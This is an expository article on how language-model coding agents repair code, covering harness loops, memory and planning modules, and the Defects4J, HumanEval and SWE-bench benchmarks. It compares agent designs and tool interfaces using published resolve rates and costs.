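# Language-model agents that repair and write code: planning, memory, tools and test feedback

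## What a coding agent consists of and how its work is scored

A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can read a codebase, change it, run it and act on the results. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs, add features to existing software and write whole programs. The model only takes in text and produces more text. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. The task is often an issue, which is a written bug report or change request, and the agent responds with a patch, which is a set of edits to the existing code.

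Research on coding agents grew out of automated program repair, which aims to fix bugs with little human help, and code generation, which aims to produce programs from descriptions. Each field developed its own benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and scoring habits. Anyone checking a claim that one agent beats another needs to know those of both fields.

### From one model call to a loop

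Suppose a shop's Python code contains this function:

```python
def apply_discount(price, discount):
    return price + discount
```

Suppose a customer complains that a discount of 20 on an item costing 100 produced a bill of 120. If a programmer pastes the function and the complaint into a chat window, a current model will return the function with the plus sign changed to a minus. This takes a single model call, but the programmer has to find the function first, then paste the corrected version back and check whether the change broke anything else.

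An agent takes over those chores. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, does this. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's message. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a shell command to run. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message and no tool call.

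On the discount bug, the trajectory (the full record of the run) might go like this. The model requests a search for `apply_discount`, which finds it in `pricing.py` and `invoice.py`. The model requests the text of `pricing.py`, changes the plus to a minus and runs the tests. An invoice test now fails, because someone had worked around the bug by passing a negative discount. The model requests `invoice.py`, removes the workaround, runs the tests again and reports that it has finished. Nobody scripted these steps in advance, and the model opened `invoice.py` only because the failed test result had been added to its prompt.

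Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also use this repeated contact with an environment to decide which systems to include in their survey, *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Software Engineering*. They concede that a lone model, which takes in text and puts out text, could count as a naive agent, but their survey of 106 papers leaves out systems that only process a prompt and never act on feedback.

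The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the whole conversation again each time. It keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. The prompt grows with every tool call, and Bolin notes that a single user request could lead to hundreds of them. The prompt must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

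### The four modules

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2023, gives the most general description of a coding agent's components. It divides an agent into profile, memory, planning and action modules.

The profile is the agent's assigned role, usually a few lines of the prompt. The survey also covers agents that simulate people, so the profiles it describes can include age, gender and personality. A coding agent's profile needs less detail. It might read "you maintain this shop's payment code; make the smallest change that resolves the issue; do not edit the tests." With a code reviewer's profile, the same model might comment on the plus sign without changing it. Systems that split work among agents give each agent its own profile.

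Memory comes in two kinds. Short-term memory is whatever the context window currently holds, which for the discount bug means the search hits, the two files and the failing test. Long-term memory is a store outside the model that the agent can query, and it might hold a note from last month's run that `invoice.py` passes negative discounts. To decide which notes to bring back, Wang and colleagues condense the existing methods into one rule. For a query q, the agent retrieves the memory m with the highest value of

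α · recency(q, m) + β · relevance(q, m) + γ · importance(m)

where the weights α, β and γ are the designer's choice. Many systems set α and γ to zero and go by relevance alone. That would suit the invoice note, which is old but on the point. The designer also has to decide how to merge near-duplicate notes and what to delete when the store is full.

Planning is how the agent orders its work, and the survey mainly distinguishes plans by whether feedback can alter them. A plan without feedback for the discount bug would be to find the function, change the sign and stop. This takes little computation, but it would have shipped broken invoices. Wang and colleagues consider planning without feedback suitable mainly for simple tasks with few steps, and the discount bug looks like one until the invoice test fails. With feedback, that failure sends the agent back to revise its plan. Feedback can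 also come from a person or from a model that criticises the work so far. ReAct, a widely used pattern, builds the prompt from repeated triplets of a thought, an act and an observation of what the act produced.

The action module carries out the agent's decisions, which here means the search, the file reads, the edits and the test runs. It is the only module that touches the codebase directly. The profile influences memory and planning, and all three influence what the agent does.

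The four modules are best taken as a checklist for describing an agent, because a working agent need not implement them as separate components. In Codex, the profile is part of the instructions, short-term memory is the prompt itself, and the plan is handled by a tool, `update_plan`, listed alongside the shell. The SWE-bench maintainers, whose benchmark is described below, run a leaderboard with an even simpler harness, which gives every model only a bash shell and "a simple ReAct agent loop".

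Surveys of software engineering often replace "profile" with "perception", the intake of information from the environment. Liu and colleagues list planning, memory, perception and action. *Agents in Software Engineering* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists perception, memory and action, and puts reasoning under action. The change suits the field because an agent's input may be source code, a syntax tree or a sketch of a user interface, and its personality hardly matters. In the loop above, perception is the tool output that the harness appends to the prompt.

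### Program repair before agents

The definition of success for coding agents comes from program repair. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines the repair task as finding a minimal change to a program P that makes it satisfy a specification S it currently violates. In practice the test suite stands in for S, and at least one of its tests fails on the buggy program. A classical tool localises the fault (finds the code that must change), generates candidate patches and runs the tests on each. GenProg, the founding system of 2009, searched for patches by genetic programming. Template-based tools such as TBar applied edit patterns that experts had written by hand. A template that swaps one arithmetic operator for another would fix `apply_discount`, but such a tool cannot fix a bug that fits none of its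 patterns. Neural networks trained on past fixes came next, followed by large language models from 2020. *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the later steps from a single prompt with a single answer, through prompting over several turns, to agents. In the simplest looped version, the model writes the code and a script runs the steps in a fixed order, sending the test failure back to the model for another try.

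### Three benchmarks

The oldest of the three benchmarks, *Defects4J*, comes from research on software testing, where researchers commonly planted faults by hand because real bugs are hard to extract and reproduce. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) instead collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. Version 3.0.1 has 854 bugs from 17 projects, and its maintainers also point to program-repair scripts built on it. Each bug has an entry in the project's issue tracker, and the project's developers fixed it in a single commit (one recorded change) that modified source code. The *Defects4J* maintainers then removed any unrelated refactoring and new features from that commit by hand to produce the reference fix. Each bug also has a triggering test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and the failure is neither random nor dependent on the order of the tests. Exact reproduction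 still requires setting the computer's time zone to Los Angeles, because some tests otherwise fail unexpectedly.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a code generation benchmark of 164 small Python problems, each with a function signature, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model, Codex (a predecessor of today's product of that name), on a large share of GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from a variety of sources. They scored programs by running the tests instead of using the older method of measuring how closely the output resembles a reference solution, because wrong programs often resembled the reference more than right ones did.

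A HumanEval problem fits on one screen and has no codebase around it, whereas the tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) come from real projects. The researchers gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the original fix, and kept the candidate only if it installed and ran cleanly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class that the original fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. Of the 2,294 remaining tasks, 850 come from the web framework Django, so more than a third of the score depends on one project.

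For each task the agent receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix. On average that codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, of which the original developers edited about 33. The tests that came with their fix stay hidden. This is a real difference from classical repair, where the tool has the failing test in hand from the start. Grading then runs as follows:

1. The grading script restores the old codebase, installs it and adds the hidden tests.
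2. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, the script tries to correct its formatting, and a second failure scores zero.
3. It runs all the tests in the test files that the original fix changed.
4. It looks up the results for two stored lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. PASS_TO_PASS holds those that passed both times.
5. It counts the task as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the output counts as failed.

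The median task has one test on the first list and 51 on the second. Suppose an agent changes the sign in `apply_discount` and ignores `invoice.py`. The discount test starts passing, but the invoice test stops passing, so the task counts as unresolved. This failure is detected only if the invoice test is in a file that the original fix changed, because step 3 doesn't run tests in other files.

The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in 2023. A keyword search chose the files, and the model wrote one patch, with no loop. Most later results use one of two subsets, Lite or Verified. Lite has 300 tasks, mainly bug fixes, that are more self-contained. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released Verified in August 2024 to fix the overly specific tests and vague issue texts that *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024)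 lists among the original's problems. The top score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026) advised against further use of the subset because of faulty tests and contamination, which means that training data included benchmark tasks or their solutions.

### Resolve rate and pass@k

The usual score on SWE-bench is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted patch passes all grading tests. A patch that fails even one test gets no credit.

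HumanEval brought a different measure into common use. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and look, but the result varies a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts (200 in their case), count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

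where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible draw of k attempts, and the numerator counts the draws made up entirely of failures. Averaging the result over all problems gives the benchmark score.

Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. Then pass@1 is 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 0.30, the share of attempts that passed, and pass@3 is 1 − C(7, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Estimating pass@3 as 1 − (1 − 0.30)³ instead gives 0.66. This estimate treats the attempts as drawn with replacement and is too low on average.

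The estimator is still in use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several programming languages, uses pass@1 as its primary metric. When an agent makes one attempt per task, pass@1 equals the resolve rate. For larger k, pass@k and the resolve rate differ, and published figures should be read with some care, partly because the best sampling settings depend on k. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature (the randomness of the output) of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because variety helps when only one sample has to succeed.

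Pass@k assumes that someone uses the hidden tests to pick a correct attempt from the k attempts. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests used to choose among them. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%, so a user without the tests would have kept about a sixth of the gain.

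## Deciding how much of the repair procedure to fix in advance

In the discount example, the model chose every step itself. The harness designer could instead have written the order into code: search for the function, request a patch, run the tests, stop. In such a fixed pipeline, ordinary code runs the steps and calls the model only to fill in each one. In a free loop, the model picks every action from all its tools. In a guided loop, which lies between the two, the model still picks its actions, but the harness divides the run into stages or restricts which tools the model can use at a given moment. *PatchPilot* (2025), which describes its own repair system, calls the fixed pipeline human-based planning and the free loop agent-based planning.

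A fixed order of steps makes cost predictable and mistakes easy to trace. But the designer must guess in advance what every bug will need, and few designers would have guessed that `invoice.py` was passing negative discounts. An agent in a free loop can investigate an unexpected finding like that one, but it can also spend steps on something irrelevant. Three systems from 2024 differ in how much of the procedure they fix in advance.

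### A loop guided by rules

Before agents, scripted repair loops also determined the model's input, which was usually the buggy code and sometimes the failing test. If the fix needed a constant from another file, the model could not look it up. *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) lets the model choose what to look up and when.

RepairAgent runs for at most 40 cycles by default, with one command in each. After each command the harness updates parts of the prompt. Four of the prompt's eight sections never change:

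- the role, which is fixing Java bugs without help from a person
- the goals, which include trying simple fixes before complex ones
- the guidelines, with a list of common fix patterns
- the reply format, which asks for the model's thoughts and a single command

The other four change during the run. They hold the current state, the tools available in that state, everything gathered so far, and the last command with its result.

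The agent has 14 tools. Four read code: a range of lines, the names of a file's classes and methods, the body of one method, or the failing tests. Two search the codebase, one by keyword and one for calls similar to a given call. One uses a language model to write a method body, one runs the tests, and one locates the fault. Another, `write_fix`, applies a patch, runs the test suite and undoes the patch if a test fails. Because many attempts are nearly right, `write_fix` also requests up to 30 variants of the patch and tests those. The last four tools only move the agent between states.

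| State | What the model does there | Commands that lead out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the bug | Reads the failing tests and the code around the fault | `express_hypothesis` moves on to collecting information |
| Collect information | Looks for code that could help with a fix | `write_fix` moves on to trying a fix |
| Try to fix the bug | Submits patches and sees the test results | `collect_more_information` or `discard_hypothesis` goes back; `goal_accomplished` ends the run |
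| Done | Nothing further | None |

Bouzenia and colleagues added these states because the model often explored aimlessly without them. The rules are fairly loose, since the model can change state at any time by calling the right command. The harness also corrects small errors, such as an argument named `path` where the tool expects `file_path`, and flags exact repeats of earlier commands.

To see what the states contributed, the researchers removed them and reran the agent on 100 randomly chosen bugs. It fixed 14 instead of 21, and the cost rose from $16 to $31. A gap of seven bugs in one run is only a rough measure of the states' effect. The typical failure without them was to propose a fix, usually a wrong one, before collecting any information. Removing the search tools did more damage (11 fixed), as did clearing the gathered information after each cycle (6 fixed), so access to information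 seems to have mattered more than the rules about when to seek it.

On all 835 bugs in Defects4J, RepairAgent produced 186 plausible patches, meaning patches that pass the available tests. The researchers judged 164 of them correct. With GPT-3.5 as the model, each bug took about 270,000 tokens, or 14 cents. As is common in program repair research, the agent was given the files and lines changed in the real fix. When an ordinary fault-localisation tool supplied the locations instead, the agent fixed 16 bugs in a sample of 100 rather than 21, and the cost rose by 81%. Someone starting from a customer's complaint has no list of faulty lines, so 164 overstates how many of these bugs RepairAgent would fix in practice.

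RepairAgent's total was also barely ahead of the 162 bugs fixed by ChatRepair, an older tool that used the same model in a scripted feedback loop and cost about the same after adjusting for prices. RepairAgent's freedom to look around helped with the harder bugs but got in the way on some of the easy ones. It fixed 46 bugs that needed edits to several lines of one file, against ChatRepair's 29, but only 115 single-line bugs against 133. Bouzenia and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes wrote an elaborate fix where a small one would do.

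### Free search inside fixed stages

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) starts from the issue text alone, with no list of faulty lines. It has two stages in a fixed order, first finding the relevant code and then writing the patch. The model chooses what to search for in the first stage.

The searches run on the program's abstract syntax tree, which represents classes and methods as units rather than just lines of text. Seven commands look for a class, a method or a snippet of code, either across the whole codebase or inside a named file or class. The results are deliberately short. A search for a class, for example, returns only its signature, with the names of its methods, so the model has to run another search to read a method.

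One Django task is to make an error message for `ModelChoiceField` include the value the user tried to enter. In the first round, the model looked up that class and a similar one, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and guessed that both would have a `clean` method. `ModelChoiceField` didn't have one, but its signature listed `to_python` and `validate`, which the issue had not mentioned. The model read both in the next round and found that `to_python` raised the error without the value. The similar class already included the value in its message, so the model had an example to copy.

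After each round of searches, the harness prompts the model to judge whether it has enough context, for up to ten rounds. Zhang and Fan call this stratified search. The model can request several searches at once, because a single method may look like enough context when it isn't, but its instructions are to request only necessary ones, because too much code is distracting. A second agent then writes the patch, with up to three attempts if the patch has the wrong format, does not apply or contains a syntax error.

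With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (19%) at $0.43 per task. SWE-agent, an early free-loop agent that worked through shell-style commands, had resolved 54 at $2.51 per task. On the full benchmark, both resolved about 12.4%. The structured search therefore resolved about as many issues at about a sixth of the cost. Of the 78 tasks that AutoCodeRover resolved in at least one of three runs, Zhang and Fan found a correct patch for 51, so passing the benchmark's tests did not guarantee a correct repair.

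SWE-agent resolved 23 of the SWE-bench Lite tasks that AutoCodeRover missed. AutoCodeRover missed them mainly because its model called search commands that did not exist, such as one for finding a file by name, and often failed to recover from the resulting error message. A designer who restricts the list of actions has to anticipate everything the model will need.

### A pipeline with no loop

A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed to choose any steps at all. Their system runs the same sequence on every issue:

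1. The model reads the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and lists suspicious files. A text-similarity search suggests more, and the harness keeps three.
2. The model sees only the class and function headers of those files and picks the ones worth reading.
3. It reads their code and marks the places to edit. The harness repeats this step four times, since the answers vary.
4. For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40.
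5. The model writes 40 candidate reproduction tests, which should fail because of the reported bug and pass once it is gone. The harness runs them on the unmodified code, drops those that do not show the problem and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. The harness runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then drops patches that fail the reproduction test, unless all of them do, and submits the most common patch that remains.

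With GPT-4o, this resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32%) at $0.70 each. No open-source agent had done better at the time, though some commercial systems had, the best of which reached 43%. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 55 tasks at $2.53 each.

Xia and colleagues gave three reasons why agents might do worse. Models make mistakes when calling tools, and each mistake wastes a turn. They also choose among many possible actions with few checks, and after 30 or 40 turns it is hard to find the bad decision. Finally, they are poor at discounting misleading feedback, so one wrong step can spoil the rest. All three reasons depend on the abilities of 2024 models, and any of them could stop applying as models improve.

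The pipeline's own weakness is that it cannot return to an earlier step. In 18% of the tasks, the first step missed a file that the original developers changed. By the end of the third step, a typical set of locations covered the developers' edits in only about half the tasks. Some of the other tasks can still be solved, because a fix can sometimes go elsewhere, but an agent that found nothing in the first file could have opened another. When an issue gave no clue to the location, the closed-source agents did better than Agentless, which Xia and colleagues attributed to the agents' code search tools.

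### What the Agentless result leaves open

The 96 to 55 result doesn't prove that a loop adds nothing, because Agentless and SWE-agent differ in more than who chooses the steps. An agent can run its patch, read the failure, revise the patch and run it again. Agentless writes all its patches before testing any of them, without giving the model the test results, so removing the loop also removed repeated execution. Agentless also chooses from 40 patches, whereas SWE-agent works on a single solution.

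Xia and colleagues also tested how much each way of choosing a patch contributed. When the harness ignored all test results and submitted the most common of the 40 patches, it resolved 77 tasks. Adding the existing tests raised that to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. So sampling and voting alone beat SWE-agent with the same model, and filtering with tests added 19 tasks. A perfect way of picking among the patches would have resolved 126. Many of the reproduction tests were flawed: 213 of the 300 tasks got one that showed the problem, but only 94 of those tests correctly reported success when the developers' own fix was applied.

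None of these figures measures the effect of returning test failures to the model, which a fixed procedure can also do. ChatRepair did it with a script and roughly matched RepairAgent. *PatchPilot* notes that Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis or its patches after the patches fail validation. PatchPilot's own workflow adds a refinement stage that returns partly correct patches to the model with the test results. On the public SWE-bench leaderboards, PatchPilot scored 41.3% on Lite against 40.7% for an updated Agentless, and 64.6% against 50.8% on Verified. The entries may have used different models, so the larger gap on Verified is weak evidence that refinement helps.

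The 2024 results support a narrower conclusion than the paper claims. GPT-4o gained little from choosing its own steps in the open-source harnesses then available, and when the steps were fixed, drawing many cheap samples and filtering them decently made up for that lost gain.

### Which designs prevailed as models improved

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, classified all 178 entries submitted to the Lite and Verified leaderboards up to July 2025. They looked at who set the order of the steps and how many agents took part. Some systems in their fixed group run stages in a set order but put an agent with its own loop inside one or more of them. Their results for Verified, leaving out 16 entries with too little documentation, were:

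| Control over the steps | Agents | Entries | Median resolve rate | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | None | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed stages, with an agent inside | One | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed stages, with agents inside | Several | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Guided loop | One | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Guided loop | Several | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| Free loop | One | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
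| Free loop | Several | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |

Pipelines with no agent score lower than the other designs. None of the others is clearly best, and the top fixed, guided and free systems score within two points of each other. Popularity changed more clearly than scores did. On the older Lite leaderboard, agentless pipelines outnumbered single-agent free loops by 23 to 10, but on Verified, which drew most of the later entries, free loops led by 31 to 14. One of those free loops was Anthropic's, which used a deliberately minimal harness to give the model as much control as possible.

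The medians are not a fair comparison, however, because the pipeline group includes the benchmark's own early one-patch baselines, which never scored above 7%. Models also changed a lot over the period. SWE-agent's score on Verified rose from 22.4% with GPT-4 to 66.6% in 2025, a larger gain than most differences between designs in the table.

A better comparison gives every design the same model. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison on SWE-bench Lite, as part of testing whether adding a diagnosis of the failure helps repair agents. The baseline runs, which omit the diagnosis, compare Agentless with SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that chooses its own steps and has only a shell. The runs used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 27B.

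| Design | Resolved, Haiku 4.5 | Resolved, Qwen3.5 | Tokens per run, Haiku 4.5 | Cost per run, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 40.3% | 1.54 million | $0.29 |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 23.0% | 3.16 million | $0.61 |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 31.7% | 0.19 million | $0.31 |

With Haiku 4.5, both free loops resolved nearly twice as many tasks as the Agentless pipeline. The pipeline's earlier price advantage had also mostly disappeared. mini-SWE-agent used eight times as many tokens as Agentless but cost slightly less per run, because most of those tokens were text it had already sent, for which Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price.

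The Haiku 4.5 results may understate how well Agentless works. It did better with the weaker model, which is suspicious, and 109 of its 300 Haiku runs ended without a patch. Smytzek and colleagues also had to leave out its text-similarity search. But even if those 109 runs had produced patches that succeeded as often as the others, its success rate would have been only about 46%.

The Qwen3.5 results are less favorable to free loops. SWE-agent did worse than the pipeline, largely because the model failed to stop and exhausted the budget in 223 of 300 runs. But mini-SWE-agent beat the pipeline with the same model, and two further rounds of runs gave the same ranking. A weak model is therefore not in itself a reason to give up the loop, since the results also depend on the harness.

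Smytzek and colleagues also rebuilt AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent for this benchmark, but let both run the tests used for grading, so their scores are not comparable with the others. Even with those tests, the rebuilt RepairAgent resolved only 44.3% with Haiku 4.5, well below mini-SWE-agent's score without them. Its limit of 40 commands probably doesn't explain the low score, since half of its successful fixes came within the first 12. The port from Java to Python may have lowered its score, but the states that helped GPT-3.5 did not give a newer model an advantage over a plain shell.

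### When each choice suits

For a capable model and bugs whose location is unclear, a free loop is now the sensible starting point. It lets the agent go back after a wrong guess, and the harness takes little work to build. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports the typical problems with a free loop in a neighbouring field, the design of recommender systems. The team it describes began with a coded workflow and found that each new kind of input needed another branch in the code. The team then let the agent decide what to read and repair. The agent sometimes kept reading without committing to a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer.

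The team's remedy was to require the agent to submit a complete proposal first and then work only on whatever is blocking approval. This example is the best argument for a guided loop. A rule is worth adding when it targets a failure that appears repeatedly in the logs. Long repairs seem to call for such rules. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) starts from mini-SWE-agent's free loop and adds back control over phases and a persistent record of the work. RepairAgent's states also began as a fix for an observed failure. The newer results suggest that such rules need retesting whenever the model changes.

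Fixed pipelines remain useful when the task is narrow and every run should follow the same steps. If a bug tracker already identifies the faulty function, there is little to explore. Fixed pipelines can also help with training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains general-purpose reasoning models, uses a simplified Agentless for its software engineering tasks. The harness handles the procedure, so reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, can focus on patch writing. If the model chose its own steps over a long run, it would be harder to tell which of a hundred actions led to the reward.

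Some decisions should not be left to the model in any design. AgentX gave its agent control of the investigation, but the harness kept control of permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery. A coding agent needs the same limits, because a model that can choose its next command could run a destructive one or continue indefinitely.

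## Giving the agent tools to read, search and edit code

The harness can enforce limits like these because the model acts only through tool calls. The tools' design determines what the model can request, how much it sees afterwards and how easily a request goes wrong.

### From a request to a result

The harness describes each tool in the prompt with a name, a short explanation and a list of arguments with their types. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could swap. In simplified form, its editing tool looks like this:

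```json
{"name": "edit_file",
 "description": "Replace an exact string in a file",
 "arguments": {"path": "string", "old_text": "string",
               "new_text": "string", "replace_all": "boolean"}}
```

To fix the discount bug, the model would write:

```json
{"name": "edit_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "pricing.py",
               "old_text": "return price + discount",
               "new_text": "return price - discount"}}
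```

The harness parses this request and looks up the tool. It rejects any path outside the project folder, and any edit to a file that the model has not read or that has changed since the model read it. Depending on a permission rule, the harness then allows the action, refuses it or asks the user. It makes the edit and adds the result to the prompt, cutting it to 24,000 characters if necessary. After an edit to a Python file, it also runs a quick check for syntax errors and undefined names. The harness returns errors to the model as ordinary text, so a failed request uses up a turn but does not crash the run.

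Tool descriptions also lengthen every model call. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the system prompt and tool definitions together take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

### SWE-agent's interface for models

Early agents mostly worked through software made for people, such as the Linux shell. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that a model needs its own interface, because a person can skim past irrelevant output but a model has to process every token and may be distracted. They called the agent's commands and the format of the replies an agent-computer interface.

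SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines above and below them. Its search commands list at most 50 matches. If a query finds more, the model gets only a suggestion to narrow it. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If the new text introduces a syntax error, the harness discards the edit and returns the error to the model. The harness also shortens all but the last five tool outputs to one line each.

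Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite:

| Change to the interface | Resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old outputs kept | 15.0% |
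| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a shell utility that is awkward for multi-line changes and prints nothing when it succeeds. Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the model stepped through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

The smaller differences are less certain. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so a three-point drop could be due to chance. The SWE-agent paper's headline gain of 10.7 points over a plain shell is also overstated, because SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt and the shell agent did not. With a similar example, the shell agent resolved 11.0%, which reduces the gain to 7 points.

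The syntax check addressed failed edits, which occurred in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

### Code and shell commands as actions

Another approach is to let the model write programs instead of filling in a tool's arguments. In CodeAct, a design from 2024, each action is Python code that the harness executes. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, adopted this idea and combined a Python interpreter with a shell. A single action can contain a loop, for example one that finds every call to `apply_discount` and prints the surrounding lines. This would take several requests with tools such as `edit_file`.

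mini-SWE-agent, from the SWE-agent team, drops the special interface and keeps only the shell. Each command runs independently of the one before, so changing directory in one command has no effect on the next. The history is a single growing list of messages that the harness never summarises. This makes a run easy to inspect, but a long one can overflow the context window. With one mid-sized model, Liu and Han lost 11 of 45 difficult runs that way, though the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

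Live-SWE-agent (2025) also starts with little more than a shell, but its model can write new tools as scripts during a repair and then call them. On the discount bug, it might write a script that lists every caller of a function and the arguments it passes. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts such temporary tools among the code that agents create for their own use, and describes this area as relatively underexplored.

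### Holding the model fixed

Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence on when special tools help. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks), both with a full set of tools (a shell plus commands for reading, searching and editing) and with little besides the shell.

| Model | Verified, full tools | Verified, shell | Cost per Verified task, full tools / shell | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell |
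|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 / $0.03 | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 / $0.35 | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 / $1.11 | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 / $1.72 | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the benefit of special tools disappears as the models get larger. The smallest model kept calling tools it had learned to use in training but that the shell-only harness did not have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call. On SWE-bench, the largest model made 32% fewer calls with only the shell, apparently because it combined several operations in one command.

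Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with full tools, but without them it lost 23 points and ended a third of its runs without editing any file. The effect of removing tools seems to depend on how well a model's training has prepared it for the particular interface and task, not simply on whether the model is weak or strong. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once. The shell-only version also lost the automatic checks on edits, so the table compares whole interfaces and not just lists of tools.

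For more recent models, the choice between complete harnesses usually makes little difference to the score. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

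They also removed tools from Claude Code while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the model. The agent solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks with all its tools, 36 and 37 without the editing tools, and 34 without the shell. This model did about as well with either the shell or the editing tools as it did with both.

OpenCode was an exception with Qwen3.8-27B, trailing the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the easier ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found similarly broad agreement on sequences of requests to the same codebase. Under the Codex CLI, OpenHands or pi harness, between 67% and 90% of the sequences got the same verdict as under mini-SWE-agent.

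Harnesses differ more consistently in cost, though the cheapest one depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three despite its short prompt, taking 141 steps to Claude Code's 104. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Terminal-Bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another that used a sixty-fifth of the input tokens.

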